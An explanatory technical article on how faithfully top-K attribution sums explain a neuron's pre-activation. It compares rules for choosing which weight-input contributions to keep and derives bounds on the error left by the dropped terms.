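# How faithful are top-K attribution sums? Explaining a neuron by its largest weight-input products

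## What is a neuron's attribution sum, and why shorten it?

A neural network is made of many simple units called neurons, each of which computes a number from a long list of inputs. An attribution sum explains that number by splitting it into parts, one for each input. A top-K attribution sum keeps only the K highest-ranked parts, where K is usually small enough for a person to read through the list. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these shortened sums to explain why a neuron responded to a particular sentence or image. The quality of the explanation depends on the omitted parts, which may add up to a large amount even if each is small.

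### A neuron and its contributions

A neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. In the first layer of an image network these are pixel values. Deeper in, they are the outputs of earlier neurons, and in a language model they are often the entries of the vector that stands for a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The neuron has a weight wᵢ for each input and one extra number, the bias b. Training sets the weights and the bias, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. The neuron multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

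z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The result z is called the pre-activation because, as *Compressing What Matters* (2026) explains for neurons in language models, it usually goes next into a nonlinear activation function such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron fires when its output is above zero.

Each product of a weight and its input is a contribution, cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. A positive contribution pushes the neuron towards firing and a negative one holds it back. The weights alone don't tell us the contributions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a forecast of capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The weights show that an extra dollar would return almost ten times as much in the second investment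 as in the first. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, they end up with $115,000, and the contributions show that $105,000 of it came from the first.

Now take an invented neuron with ten inputs, small enough to check by hand. On one particular input its contributions are:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ | x₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
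| Contribution | +5.0 | −4.0 | +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The net sum is the total of the signed contributions, excluding the bias, which here is 3.5. The gross sum is the total of their absolute values, here 15.3. The two differ so much because the positive contributions, which total 9.4, and the negative contributions, which total −5.9, partly cancel in the net sum. Adding the bias of −2.0 to the net sum gives a pre-activation of 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5. Since this is positive, the ReLU output is also 1.5.

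The neuron computes its pre-activation by adding the contributions and the bias, so they sum to it exactly. Rounding aside, a shortened sum for one neuron on one input can therefore differ from the net sum only because it leaves terms out.

Conservation means that contributions add up exactly to the quantity they explain. Ancona and colleagues note that it is also called completeness, summation to delta and, in game theory, efficiency. Completeness is the most common of these names but also the most confusing, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use it both for this property and for a separate test of what a network can still do once researchers disable the parts they have identified. Conservation matters because it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions" (*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated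 Gradients Attribution Method*, 2023). A contribution of +2.0 then means two units of pre-activation, whereas without conservation it may mean only that the contribution ranks above one of +1.0.

The bias belongs to no input, so it is simplest to keep it as a separate term, as in the example. Some methods instead spread it over the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives one decomposition in which every input receives an equal share of the bias. For the example neuron, this would lower each contribution by 0.2, so +5.0 becomes +4.8, −4.0 becomes −4.2 and the smallest term, +0.2, becomes zero. The new terms add up to the whole pre-activation, 1.5. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (2019) spreads the bias by shifting each input by an amount cⱼ before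 multiplying, which gives contributions of the form (xⱼ − cⱼ)wⱼ. With both methods, every term contains something unrelated to its own input. Spreading the bias also helps little when shortening the sum, because the bias is a single known number that nobody needs to drop.

### The choice of baseline

The product wᵢxᵢ is the amount by which the pre-activation would fall if input i were zero and the other inputs stayed the same. This compares the input with a baseline of zero, but another input x′ can be the baseline instead. Each contribution is then wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), and the contributions add up to the difference between the two pre-activations, z(x) − z(x′), because the bias cancels. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this rule for the linear steps of DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions back through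 a network layer by layer.

The choice can greatly change an input's contribution. Suppose the +5.0 in the example comes from a weight of 2.5 and an input of 2.0. If that input is 1.8 in the comparison case, its contribution is 2.5 × (2.0 − 1.8) = 0.5, although the neuron and the input it received are the same.

Arora and colleagues' experiments include the sentence openings "The parents", which calls for the verb "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Using the second as the baseline for the first cancels everything they have in common and leaves only what separates plural from singular. A zero baseline keeps the common part. Arora and colleagues use the matched sentence when they have one and zero when they do not, which is sensible, but the two sets of scores measure different things.

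In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the usual baselines: all zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training data, or something made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that authors should report the baseline along with the scores. Zero is the common default. For an input from an earlier ReLU neuron, zero naturally means that the earlier neuron is off. Ancona and colleagues point out that zero is still ambiguous, because it can be a genuine value or a placeholder for a missing one. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that researchers ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

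### Effects on later neurons and on the output

Researchers often want to know how much a neuron affects another neuron several layers later, or the network's final output. No single weight connects the two, so the usual substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the later quantity y changes as the earlier neuron's activation h changes. Activation times gradient is the product h × ∂y/∂h. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate this by analogy with linear models, which practitioners already debug by inspecting each coefficient times its feature value. They treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network. If y is the pre-activation of a neuron in the next layer, the gradient is the weight, and the product is wᵢxᵢ. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations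 with Contribution Decomposition*, note that hidden ReLU neurons can have negative contributions even though their activations are never negative, because a highly active neuron may suppress the output.

However, the terms no longer add up automatically, even after just the example neuron's own ReLU. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the pre-activation by 5.0, from 1.5 to −3.5, but lowers the output by only 1.5, because ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. Setting x₃ to zero instead lowers the pre-activation by 2.0 and the output again by 1.5, so contributions of 5.0 and 2.0 have the same effect on the output.

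Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1. But f is flat beyond x = 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero, and activation times gradient assigns zero to x, its only input.

The sum is exact again if everything between the neuron and the target is linear, biases aside. It follows from the results of Ancona and colleagues that the sum is also exact in a network that has no biases and whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. In such a network, the products of input and gradient add up to the output, because on any one input each ReLU either passes its number through unchanged or outputs zero, which leaves one large weighted sum.

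Networks in use seldom meet these conditions, so researchers have changed the method to restore conservation. Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Its terms add up to the difference between the outputs at those two points. Arora and colleagues use RelP, which takes one backward pass where their version of Integrated Gradients takes ten. RelP treats certain quantities as constants for the given input, including the attention pattern and the factor that normalises each layer's input. Where the network multiplies two activations together, RelP also halves the gradient, since each factor would otherwise receive credit for the whole product. The terms then add up to the correct total, but their slopes come from a linearised approximation of the network. Shortening the sum adds the error from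 dropped terms to any error from the approximation.

### Why drop any terms?

We shorten an attribution sum mainly because it has too many terms to read. Arora and colleagues label the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, by layer and position, and one label in layer 3 is N14335. Any unit that adds up the outputs of such a layer therefore has more than 14,000 contributions.

The team's own case study shows how much the list has to shrink. They gave the model questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, and looked for the neurons behind the answer. They kept a neuron only if its score was at least 0.5 per cent of the summed scores of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked out by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups with labels such as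 "Texas" and "say a capital". They still acknowledge, as a limitation, that a reasonably comprehensive circuit (the set of components said to carry out a behaviour) has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language models write the explanations. This pipeline also keeps only neurons whose scores exceed a threshold, then groups them. To describe what drives a group, it gives an explainer model the text with the high-scoring tokens marked. The explainer can't distinguish a token just under the threshold from one with no influence, because both are unmarked.

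Another reason to shorten the sum is that most terms may hardly matter. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018), a study of networks for sorting particle-physics events, observes that often only a few neurons in a layer contribute significantly to a given neuron in the next. The study could then approximate that neuron fairly well with a manageable number of terms. It links this observation especially to networks trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so the same may not hold for networks trained without it.

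To shorten a sum, a researcher fixes K and a rule for ranking the contributions. The top-K sum is the total, signs included, of the K contributions that the rule keeps. The remainder is the net sum minus the top-K sum, which is to say the total of everything dropped:

net sum = top-K sum + remainder

The remainder also has a sign, and a small remainder can mean either that the dropped terms are all small or that they cancel out. None of the three quantities includes the bias, so anyone comparing a top-K sum with the pre-activation has to add the bias back.

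### The right number and the right reasons

People ask two easily confused questions about a shortened sum: whether it gives roughly the right number, and whether the terms it keeps accurately explain why the neuron fired. We can answer the first from the remainder, but not the second.

A neuron with contributions of +3, +3 and −3 has a net sum of 3. The first term alone gives exactly that sum, but as an explanation it omits both the input that lowered the sum and the one that offset it. A poor estimate can also be a useful explanation. If one contribution is +4 and two hundred others are +0.01 each, the largest term alone gives 4 where the net sum is 6, but it is still useful to learn that one input contributes four hundred times as much as any other.

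Even a full sum can have the right total while misrepresenting what each input contributed. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad decomposition that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the example neuron, which has a pre-activation of 1.5, the second input contributes −4.0, but this method would give it a score of 1.5 × 4.0 / 15.3, or about +0.39. All ten scores would add up to exactly 1.5, yet an input that worked against firing would appear to support it. Conservation rules out some bad explanations, but many sets of scores satisfy it, and satisfying it doesn't guarantee that a set is meaningful.

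A correct net figure can also hide most of the activity behind it. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) examined a neuron in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The neuron was strongly active on images of a 3, but its net contribution to the network's score for 3 was small. They followed its influence along all 16,384 paths through the next two layers and found strong positive and negative effects that largely cancelled. The net figure alone would have made the neuron look unimportant.

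What counts as a true account depends partly on how it will be used. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects, meaning what would happen if someone intervened on an input. For a single neuron the two seem close, since setting one input to zero changes the pre-activation by that input's contribution. But someone who asks why a neuron fired on a sentence usually wants to know how changing the sentence would affect it, and replacing one word changes many of the neuron's inputs at once, including some that a top-K list would have dropped.

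## How are the terms to keep chosen?

Any rule for shortening an attribution sum ranks the contributions and sets a cutoff. Researchers rank either by absolute value, which puts −4.0 ahead of +2.0, or by signed value, which puts every positive term ahead of every negative one. They then keep a fixed number of terms, all terms above a set size, or enough terms to add up to a target. The table applies five such rules to the ten-input example neuron, whose net sum is 3.5, with settings chosen only for illustration.

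| Rule | Setting | Terms kept | Top-K sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed K, ranked by absolute value | K = 3 | +5.0, −4.0, +2.0 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| Fixed K, ranked by signed value | K = 3 | +5.0, +2.0, +0.8 | 7.8 | −4.3 |
| Fraction θ of the output | θ = 0.5 | +5.0 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| Threshold on each term | absolute value of at least 0.5 | +5.0, −4.0, +2.0, −1.5, +0.8, +0.6, +0.5 | 3.4 | +0.1 |
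| Share of captured mass | 80% of the gross sum | +5.0, −4.0, +2.0, −1.5 | 1.5 | +2.0 |

For the same neuron on the same input, the shortened sum ranges from 1.5 to 7.8 depending on the rule for choosing terms, so a top-K list is hard to interpret unless its author states the rule.

### A fixed number of terms

The simplest rule keeps the K contributions with the largest absolute values. No dropped term is then larger than the smallest kept one, so with n terms in all, the remainder is at most (n − K) times the size of the smallest kept term. This bound is weak. For K = 3, it allows a remainder of 7 × 2.0 = 14, four times the net sum, when the actual remainder is 0.5.

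For a list of a given length, ranking by absolute value also omits the least gross sum, but it doesn't always leave the smallest remainder. With K = 2 it keeps +5.0 and −4.0, which add up to 1.0, whereas +5.0 and −1.5 would give the exact total of 3.5. Although that second pair gives a better estimate, it is a worse explanation because it omits the second-largest contribution. A longer list doesn't always give a better estimate either. The remainders for K = 1 to 4 are −1.5, +2.5, +0.5 and +2.0.

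Ranking by signed value suits someone who wants to know what made the neuron fire. The top K terms have the largest sum of any K terms. No dropped term exceeds the smallest kept one, but dropped terms can be arbitrarily negative. If the −4.0 in the example were −40, the list for K = 3 would still be +5.0, +2.0 and +0.8, with a sum of 7.8, but the net sum would fall to −32.5.

It is still common to keep a fixed number of terms. Arora and colleagues build some of their circuits from the k neurons with the highest attribution scores. When they also select connections, they start from the top thousand neurons, which can have up to 500,000 connections between them on one example, and keep the k connections of largest magnitude. They then remove any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections.

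### A fraction of the output: the effective path

A fixed K gives the same number of terms to a neuron that one input dominates and to a neuron with hundreds of comparable inputs. Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, let the length vary. Their method finds the "effective path", the part of an image classifier that does most to produce its answer for a given image. For a neuron with output y and a chosen fraction θ between 0 and 1, it looks for the smallest set S of inputs that satisfies

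Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ θ × y, summing over the inputs i in S.

The method finds S by ranking the weight-input products by signed value and adding them from the largest down until the total reaches the target. This gives the smallest set that reaches the target, because no K terms can have a larger sum than the top K. If the top K fall short, so does every other set of K terms.

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), a later system built on the same idea, gives a small worked example. A neuron has an output of 0.46 and θ is 0.6, so the target is 0.276. The two largest products, from inputs of 1.0 and 0.1, add up to 0.3, so the selection stops there.

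The method then works backwards through the network:

1. It starts at the output neuron for the class that the network predicts, and finds S for that neuron.
2. The inputs in S are the outputs of neurons in the layer below. The method finds a new set for each of those neurons, with that neuron's own output as y.
3. It repeats this down to the first layer. All the neurons and connections that it has selected on the way form the path.

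In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input only from a small patch of the layer below, so the ranking covers the products from that patch.

A path found in this way belongs to a single image. Qiu and colleagues also merged the paths of all training images, keeping every connection that appears in at least one of them. With θ = 0.5, the merged path held these shares of each network's connections, which they call synapses:

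| Network | Share of synapses in the merged path |
|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 13.8% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% |

In all five networks, most connections are not on any training image's path. A merged path contains more connections than any one image's path, since different images add different connections. Gan and colleagues report that a single input's path generally includes fewer than 5 per cent of a network's neurons, even at θ = 0.9. When they merged paths within a class, the merged path largely stopped growing after about 100 images. None of these percentages measures how well the path alone would reproduce the network's output, because the rule includes no test of that.

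### Reaching a target is not the same as approximating it

On the example neuron, θ = 0.5 sets a target of 1.75, half the net sum. The first term, +5.0, passes this target, so the rule stops with one term that is already 143 per cent of the net sum. If the target is instead half the pre-activation of 1.5, it falls to 0.75 and the list stays the same. Even at θ = 1 the target is only 3.5, which +5.0 still passes, so raising θ to 1 doesn't make the sum more accurate for this neuron.

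The rule guarantees that the top-K sum is at least θ times the net sum, so the remainder is at most (1 − θ) times the net sum. This limits how far the top-K sum can fall below the net sum, but not how far it can rise above it. Adding terms until their sum reaches half the output shows how few inputs could have pushed the neuron that far, whereas approximating the output requires a small error in both directions. The two aims coincide only when no contribution is negative, because the running total then climbs towards the net sum and can't pass it. At θ = 0.9, the remainder would then lie between zero and a tenth of the net sum. In practice, though, contributions usually have both signs.

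The rule also never selects a negative term if the target is no higher than the net sum. The positive contributions alone add up to at least the net sum, so the running total reaches the target before the ranking gets to a negative term. In the example, −4.0 can't appear on the list at any θ up to 1. The rule also can't explain why a neuron stayed off, because a negative net sum makes the target negative, and an empty list already meets it. When the target includes the bias, a large positive bias can make the target unreachable. With a bias of +10 and positive contributions that add up to +1, the output is 11, and no list can reach half of that.

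### Critical decision paths

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines the critical decision path to include only neurons with positive scores. It scores neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation (Bach and colleagues), which passes the network's output for the predicted class back through the layers so that the scores in every layer add up to that output. In each layer, it ranks the neurons by score and keeps the highest until their sum exceeds α times the output. The neurons kept from each layer together form this path.

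Requiring scores to be positive matters less than the choice of which sums to shorten, because signed ranking already reaches any target below the full sum using only positive terms. The effective path has a separate sum and target for every neuron it visits, whereas a critical decision path has one sum per layer, and its target is always a fraction of the network's final output.

Xie and colleagues also tested values of α from 0.7 to 1.0. For each value they set the neurons on the path to zero, then did the same to all the other neurons instead, and counted how often the network's prediction changed. A good α gives a narrow path whose removal changes the prediction, while removing everything else changes little. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paths in a VGG16 network at α = 0.9 included on average 17.9 per cent of the neurons in a layer. Removing the path changed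 every prediction, and removing the rest changed 0.1 per cent of them. A VGG16 network trained on ten classes of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, needed 65.9 per cent of its neurons at the same α, and removing the rest still changed 13.2 per cent of predictions. Keeping the same fraction of the output therefore left out neurons that mattered much more in the ImageNet network.

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) still use this rule in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, revised in January 2025, to find neurons that may be responsible for a network's mistakes. They argue that a target tied to the output stays consistent across architectures and inputs, whereas a fixed threshold would need resetting. That is right about scale, since multiplying every contribution by ten leaves the selection unchanged. They also argue that the target stops very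 large positive values from having too much influence on the selection. That seems wrong for the example neuron, because its single large positive term ends the selection before any other term is included.

### Thresholds on single terms

A cumulative target takes a lot of memory and computation, because the computer has to store every product, then sort them and add them up. Gan and colleagues wanted to extract paths while a network was running, and estimated that storing the products alone would take between 9 and 420 times the usual memory. Their alternative compares each product with a fixed threshold φ as soon as the network computes it, and records the result as a single bit. They call this an absolute threshold, meaning that it isn't cumulative.

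Fixed thresholds require no sorting and are much faster. On purpose-built hardware, extracting paths with a cumulative target of θ = 0.5 took 12.3 times as long as running AlexNet normally, compared with 1.2 times for fixed thresholds. For ResNet18, the figures were 195.4 and 3.2. An even faster version picks neurons by the size of their own outputs, without waiting for the next layer. But this changes what the list means, because it can include a highly active neuron whose weight into the next neuron is close to zero.

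If the threshold applies to absolute values, every dropped term is smaller than the threshold, so the remainder is smaller than the threshold times the number of dropped terms. This guarantee is weak when many terms are dropped. For the neuron with one contribution of +4 and two hundred of +0.01, a threshold of 0.1 removes the two hundred small terms, which together make up a third of the net sum. If the threshold applies to signed values, it removes every negative term, however large, and the guarantee holds only for a positive remainder.

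The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the numbers, which can vary widely between neurons and layers. Gan and colleagues allow a different setting for each layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the plain version of the rule on Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes both images and text. It replaces parts of the model with transcoders, which are trained to imitate a layer using units that are easier to interpret. It then multiplies each unit's activation by the weight connecting it to a later unit, and drops the connection if the product's absolute value is below a small number ε.

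Arora and colleagues' threshold for the Dallas question, by contrast, is 0.5 per cent of the total token score, so it moves with the output. It also depends on sign, so neurons with negative scores drop out. 257 neurons passed, so their scores must add up to at least 128 per cent of the total. If the scores were non-negative parts of one sum, no more than 200 neurons could pass. The scores can exceed the total partly because the neurons come from many layers. Scores add up correctly within a layer, but an early neuron and a later one that it works through can both get credit for the same part of the output. The list is still useful for finding neurons, but it isn't the top-K sum of any single attribution sum, and subtracting its scores from the total doesn't give a meaningful remainder.

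### A share of the gross sum

The remaining rule in the table ranks terms by absolute value and keeps them until they account for a chosen share of the gross sum. This limits the error in both directions, because the remainder can never be larger in size than the sum of the dropped terms' absolute values. In the example, keeping at least 80 per cent of the gross sum limits the size of the remainder to 0.2 × 15.3 = 3.06. That is still 87 per cent of the net sum, because the gross sum is so much larger. The actual remainder is 2.0, so four terms with over 80 per cent of the gross sum add up to only 43 per cent of the net sum.

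Researchers now use versions of this rule on attribution graphs, which map how units throughout a model contribute to one another on a single input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether language models plan ahead, computes the influence of every unit and connection on the output. It keeps the fewest units that account for 80 per cent of the total influence, and the fewest connections that account for 98 per cent.

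*DifFRACT* (2026), which carries the approach over to diffusion models, a type of image generator, shows how such an influence score works. The method takes the absolute value of each connection into a unit and divides it by the sum of the absolute values of all connections into that unit. For the example neuron, this gives the inputs contributing +5.0 and −4.0 shares of 33 and 26 per cent. To get the influence of a unit further back, the method multiplies the shares along every path from that unit to the target and adds up the results:

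B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is the table of shares, I is the identity matrix, and the nth power of A covers the paths with n steps. A typical graph has about a thousand units and 100,000 connections before pruning. *DifFRACT* prunes the units first and then the connections.

Choosing by influence is the same as choosing by captured mass only when there is one layer of inputs. With more layers, a three-step path adds to the influence of every unit along it, so keeping 80 per cent of the total influence doesn't mean keeping 80 per cent of the output, or even 80 per cent of any one neuron's gross sum. Influence also ignores sign, so a unit that strongly suppresses the output scores as highly as one that strongly supports it. This helps someone who wants to find both, provided that the graph keeps the original signed values.

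*SCAN* (2026), a method for editing what a language model knows, also combines direct and indirect effects in this way. It adds up scores from the highest down until the total reaches a threshold τ, then discards the remaining connections. In any rule of this kind, absolute scores bound the error in both directions, but signed scores can overshoot, as the effective path does.

### Ranking as a first filter

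Some recent work uses the ranking only to shortlist neurons for further testing. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP scores to pick 1,024 candidate neurons in Pythia-1B, a small open language model, and then runs causal tests to decide which of them belong in the circuit. For the shortlist, K only has to be large enough to include the neurons that matter, and the sum of the dropped terms doesn't have to be small.

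The study also tested how much the candidates depend on the scoring method. Using a matched sentence as the baseline instead of zero left the top 50 neurons in the same order and kept 944 of the 1,024 candidates. Counting effects that pass through later neurons changed the ranking more. The two lists shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024.

All 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 by both RelP and Integrated Gradients, which suggests that a much shorter list would have been enough. But this evidence is partly circular, because the causal tests could only confirm neurons already among the candidates. An important neuron that RelP ranked below 1,024 could not have appeared in the circuit.

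## How large is the error from the discarded terms?

For one neuron on one input, subtracting the top-K sum from the full sum gives the exact error. Bounds help when a reader has only the published list, when a researcher must choose K before seeing the inputs, or when someone wants to know how much the dropped terms could change the sum on another input, where their signs may differ. Bounds that assume nothing about the signs are the safest, but they are often too large to be useful. Assuming random signs gives much smaller estimates, but the signs in a trained network may not be random.

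### The worst case

Suppose we keep the K contributions with the largest absolute values out of n. Then

|remainder| ≤ gross sum of the dropped terms ≤ (n − K) × size of the largest dropped term.

As with the gross-sum rule, the size of the remainder can't exceed the gross sum of the dropped terms, and it equals that sum when they all share a sign. The looser limit on the right comes from counting every dropped term as if it were as large as the largest of them. If G is the gross sum of all contributions and m is the captured mass, the dropped terms have a gross sum of (1 − m)G.

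Take a neuron with 1,000 contributions whose sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, and keep the largest ten. The gross sum is 7.49, and the ten kept terms account for 2.93 of it, a captured mass of 39 per cent. The 990 dropped terms have a gross sum of 4.56, which is the worst-case error. If every contribution is positive, this is also the actual error, because the net sum is 7.49 and the top-ten sum is 2.93. The looser limit is 990 × 1/11 = 90, twelve times the gross sum of the whole neuron.

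### Random signs

By chance alone, 990 terms would almost never share a sign. To see what chance would usually produce, suppose that an independent coin toss decides each sign. The square of the remainder R is

R² = Σ cᵢ² + Σ cᵢcⱼ,

where i runs over the dropped terms and the products cᵢcⱼ cover all pairs of different dropped terms, in both orders. Each product is as likely to be positive as negative, so the products average out to zero and the mean of R² is the sum of the squares. The typical error, meaning the square root of that mean, is therefore √(Σ cᵢ²).

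The typical error in the example is 0.31, about a fifteenth of the worst case. The chance of an error more than four times that size is less than 1 in 1,000, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent terms. The typical error is small because squaring gives large terms more weight. The ten kept terms make up 39 per cent of the gross sum but 94 per cent of the sum of squares.

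The typical error also has a limit that depends only on the gross sum and K:

typical error ≤ G / (2√K).

This is a known bound on the best K-term approximation, which mathematicians often credit to Sergei Stechkin. It has a short proof. The kept terms have an average size of mG/K, and no dropped term is larger than this average. The square of each dropped term is therefore at most mG/K times the term's size. The sizes of the dropped terms total (1 − m)G, so their squares sum to at most m(1 − m)G²/K. Since m(1 − m) is never more than 1/4, taking the square root gives the bound, G/(2√K). The bound is exact for a neuron with 2K contributions of equal size.

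For a given gross sum, the bound doesn't depend on how many inputs the neuron has. The table shows how the estimates change with K in the example.

| K | Captured mass | Worst-case error | Typical error with random signs | G / (2√K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 6.49 | 0.80 | 3.74 |
| 10 | 39% | 4.56 | 0.31 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 69% | 2.30 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 91% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Going from ten terms to a hundred halves the worst-case error but cuts the typical error by more than two-thirds.

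There is some evidence that the signs in real networks are close to random. Adelman and Silberstein (2018), in *Faster Neural Network Training with Approximate Tensor Operations*, sped up training by keeping only the largest terms in each matrix multiplication. A small network for classifying handwritten digits lost no accuracy when they kept 40 per cent of the terms. They observed that its weights stayed nearly symmetric around zero during training, which made it behave much like the random matrices they had tested. But when they kept half the terms throughout a small language model, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 83.5 to 89.8. *RSC* (2022) reports that Adelman and colleagues later proved that keeping the largest terms is unbiased and has the smallest error if the weights are centred on zero.

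That proof averages over possible weights, but a trained neuron has one fixed set. Its dropped terms could be mostly positive, or mostly negative, on every input of a certain kind. People also tend to examine neurons on inputs that make them fire strongly, where more of the contributions are likely to be positive. The random-sign estimate is therefore useful for comparison, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular neuron.

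### Small terms that rise and fall together

Random signs give a small remainder because the dropped terms mostly cancel. They cancel much less if they tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that a neuron has 990 dropped terms, and that each varies around zero across a dataset with a standard deviation of 0.01. For M terms with standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the total has a standard deviation of

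σ √(M + M(M − 1)ρ).

If the terms are independent, this gives a standard deviation of 0.31. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, it gives 3.1, ten times as much. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to see on a scatter plot, but its effect adds up across the 489,555 pairs that 990 terms form. Even a correlation of 0.001 roughly doubles the variance compared with independent terms.

To see why, we can split each term into a part that all 990 terms share and a part of its own. With a correlation of 0.1, the shared part has a standard deviation of only 0.0032, a third of that of the term's own part. But the shared part is the same in every term, so the sum of the shared parts has a standard deviation of 990 × 0.0032, or 3.1. The separate parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.30. In a language model, the shared part might reflect the language or subject of the text,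 if many earlier neurons respond weakly to it.

The error depends on how the contributions are correlated, which depends on the weights as well as the inputs. When two inputs rise together, their contributions rise together only if their weights have the same sign. Otherwise, the contributions offset each other. Weights with random signs would therefore prevent most of the build-up. But a neuron that pools many weak indicators of the same feature needs weights that make their contributions add up, and training may well produce such weights.

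This problem is easy to detect by computing the remainder on many inputs and measuring how much it varies, but not by inspecting the dropped terms individually, because each is tiny. The measurement doesn't assume independence, so when the network is available, it is a better basis for choosing K than the random-sign formula.

### What ranking by size achieves

Ranking by absolute value is the best rule in two situations. Let S be any set of K terms we might keep. If we don't know the signs and want to protect against the worst case, the error to minimise is the gross sum of the terms outside S. This equals G minus the absolute values of the terms in S, so it is smallest when S holds the K largest terms. If the signs are random, the expected squared error is the sum of cᵢ² outside S. Swapping a kept term for a larger dropped one always lowers this sum, so the best S is the same.

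Neither argument applies to the actual error once we know the signs. For the ten-input neuron, another pair of terms had a sum closer to the net sum than the two largest terms did. Finding the K terms whose sum is closest to the net sum is a version of the subset-sum problem, which has no known fast general solution. Those K terms would often be a poor explanation anyway. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten terms from a thousand, so when contributions have both signs, many unrelated sets will usually come very close to the net sum.

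Correlations between contributions can also make another ranking more accurate on average than ranking by size. Suppose two contributions always have size 1 and opposite signs, and a third is independently +0.9 or −0.9. With K = 1, ranking by size keeps one of the pair and drops the other two contributions, leaving an error of 0.1 or 1.9. Keeping the third contribution instead leaves no error, because the dropped pair always cancels.

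### Adding back the average

If the remainder isn't zero on average, adding a constant to every top-K sum can improve the estimate. The constant is the remainder's average, μ, over a large set of inputs. Adding it reduces the mean squared error from the variance of the remainder plus μ² to the variance alone.

Suppose that the 990 dropped terms each average 0.005 instead of zero, with the same standard deviation of 0.01. Their sum then averages 4.95, which can be added to the top-K sum as a constant correction. If the terms are independent, this reduces the typical error from 4.96 to 0.31. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the error falls only from 5.9 to 3.1, because a constant can't correct for the variation between inputs. The explanation should list this constant on its own line, as it does the bias.

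When the list of kept terms changes from one example to the next, the average remainder has to be computed by summing the dropped terms on each example and then averaging those sums. Averaging each term over the whole dataset first, then adding up the averages of the dropped terms, can give a very wrong answer. For example, if each of 100 inputs contributes +10 on one example in ten and zero otherwise, each averages 1. A rule that keeps the nonzero terms drops about 90 zeros on a typical example, so the true remainder is zero, but the second method estimates it as about 90. The rule drops these terms when they are small, so they contribute less than their average on the examples where they are dropped.

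### Sampling terms at random

Drineas, Kannan and Mahoney, in *Fast Monte Carlo Algorithms for Matrices I*, take a different approach, which they developed for multiplying very large matrices. They choose terms at random and reweight them. For a single neuron, the method works like this:

1. Give each contribution cᵢ a probability pᵢ, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Draw s terms at random, allowing the same term to come up more than once.
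3. Divide each drawn term by s × pᵢ and add up the results.

A term with a low probability seldom appears but counts for more when it does. On average, each draw adds Σ pᵢ × cᵢ/(s × pᵢ), which is the net sum divided by s, so s draws give the net sum. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. As *Lectures on Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2017) explains, this doesn't depend on the choice of probabilities, but the variance does. If N is the net sum, the variance is

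(1/s) × (Σ cᵢ²/pᵢ − N²).

The variance is smallest when the probability of drawing each term is proportional to the term's size, pᵢ = |cᵢ|/G. It then equals (G² − N²)/s, and each drawn term adds either +G/s or −G/s to the estimate, depending on its sign.

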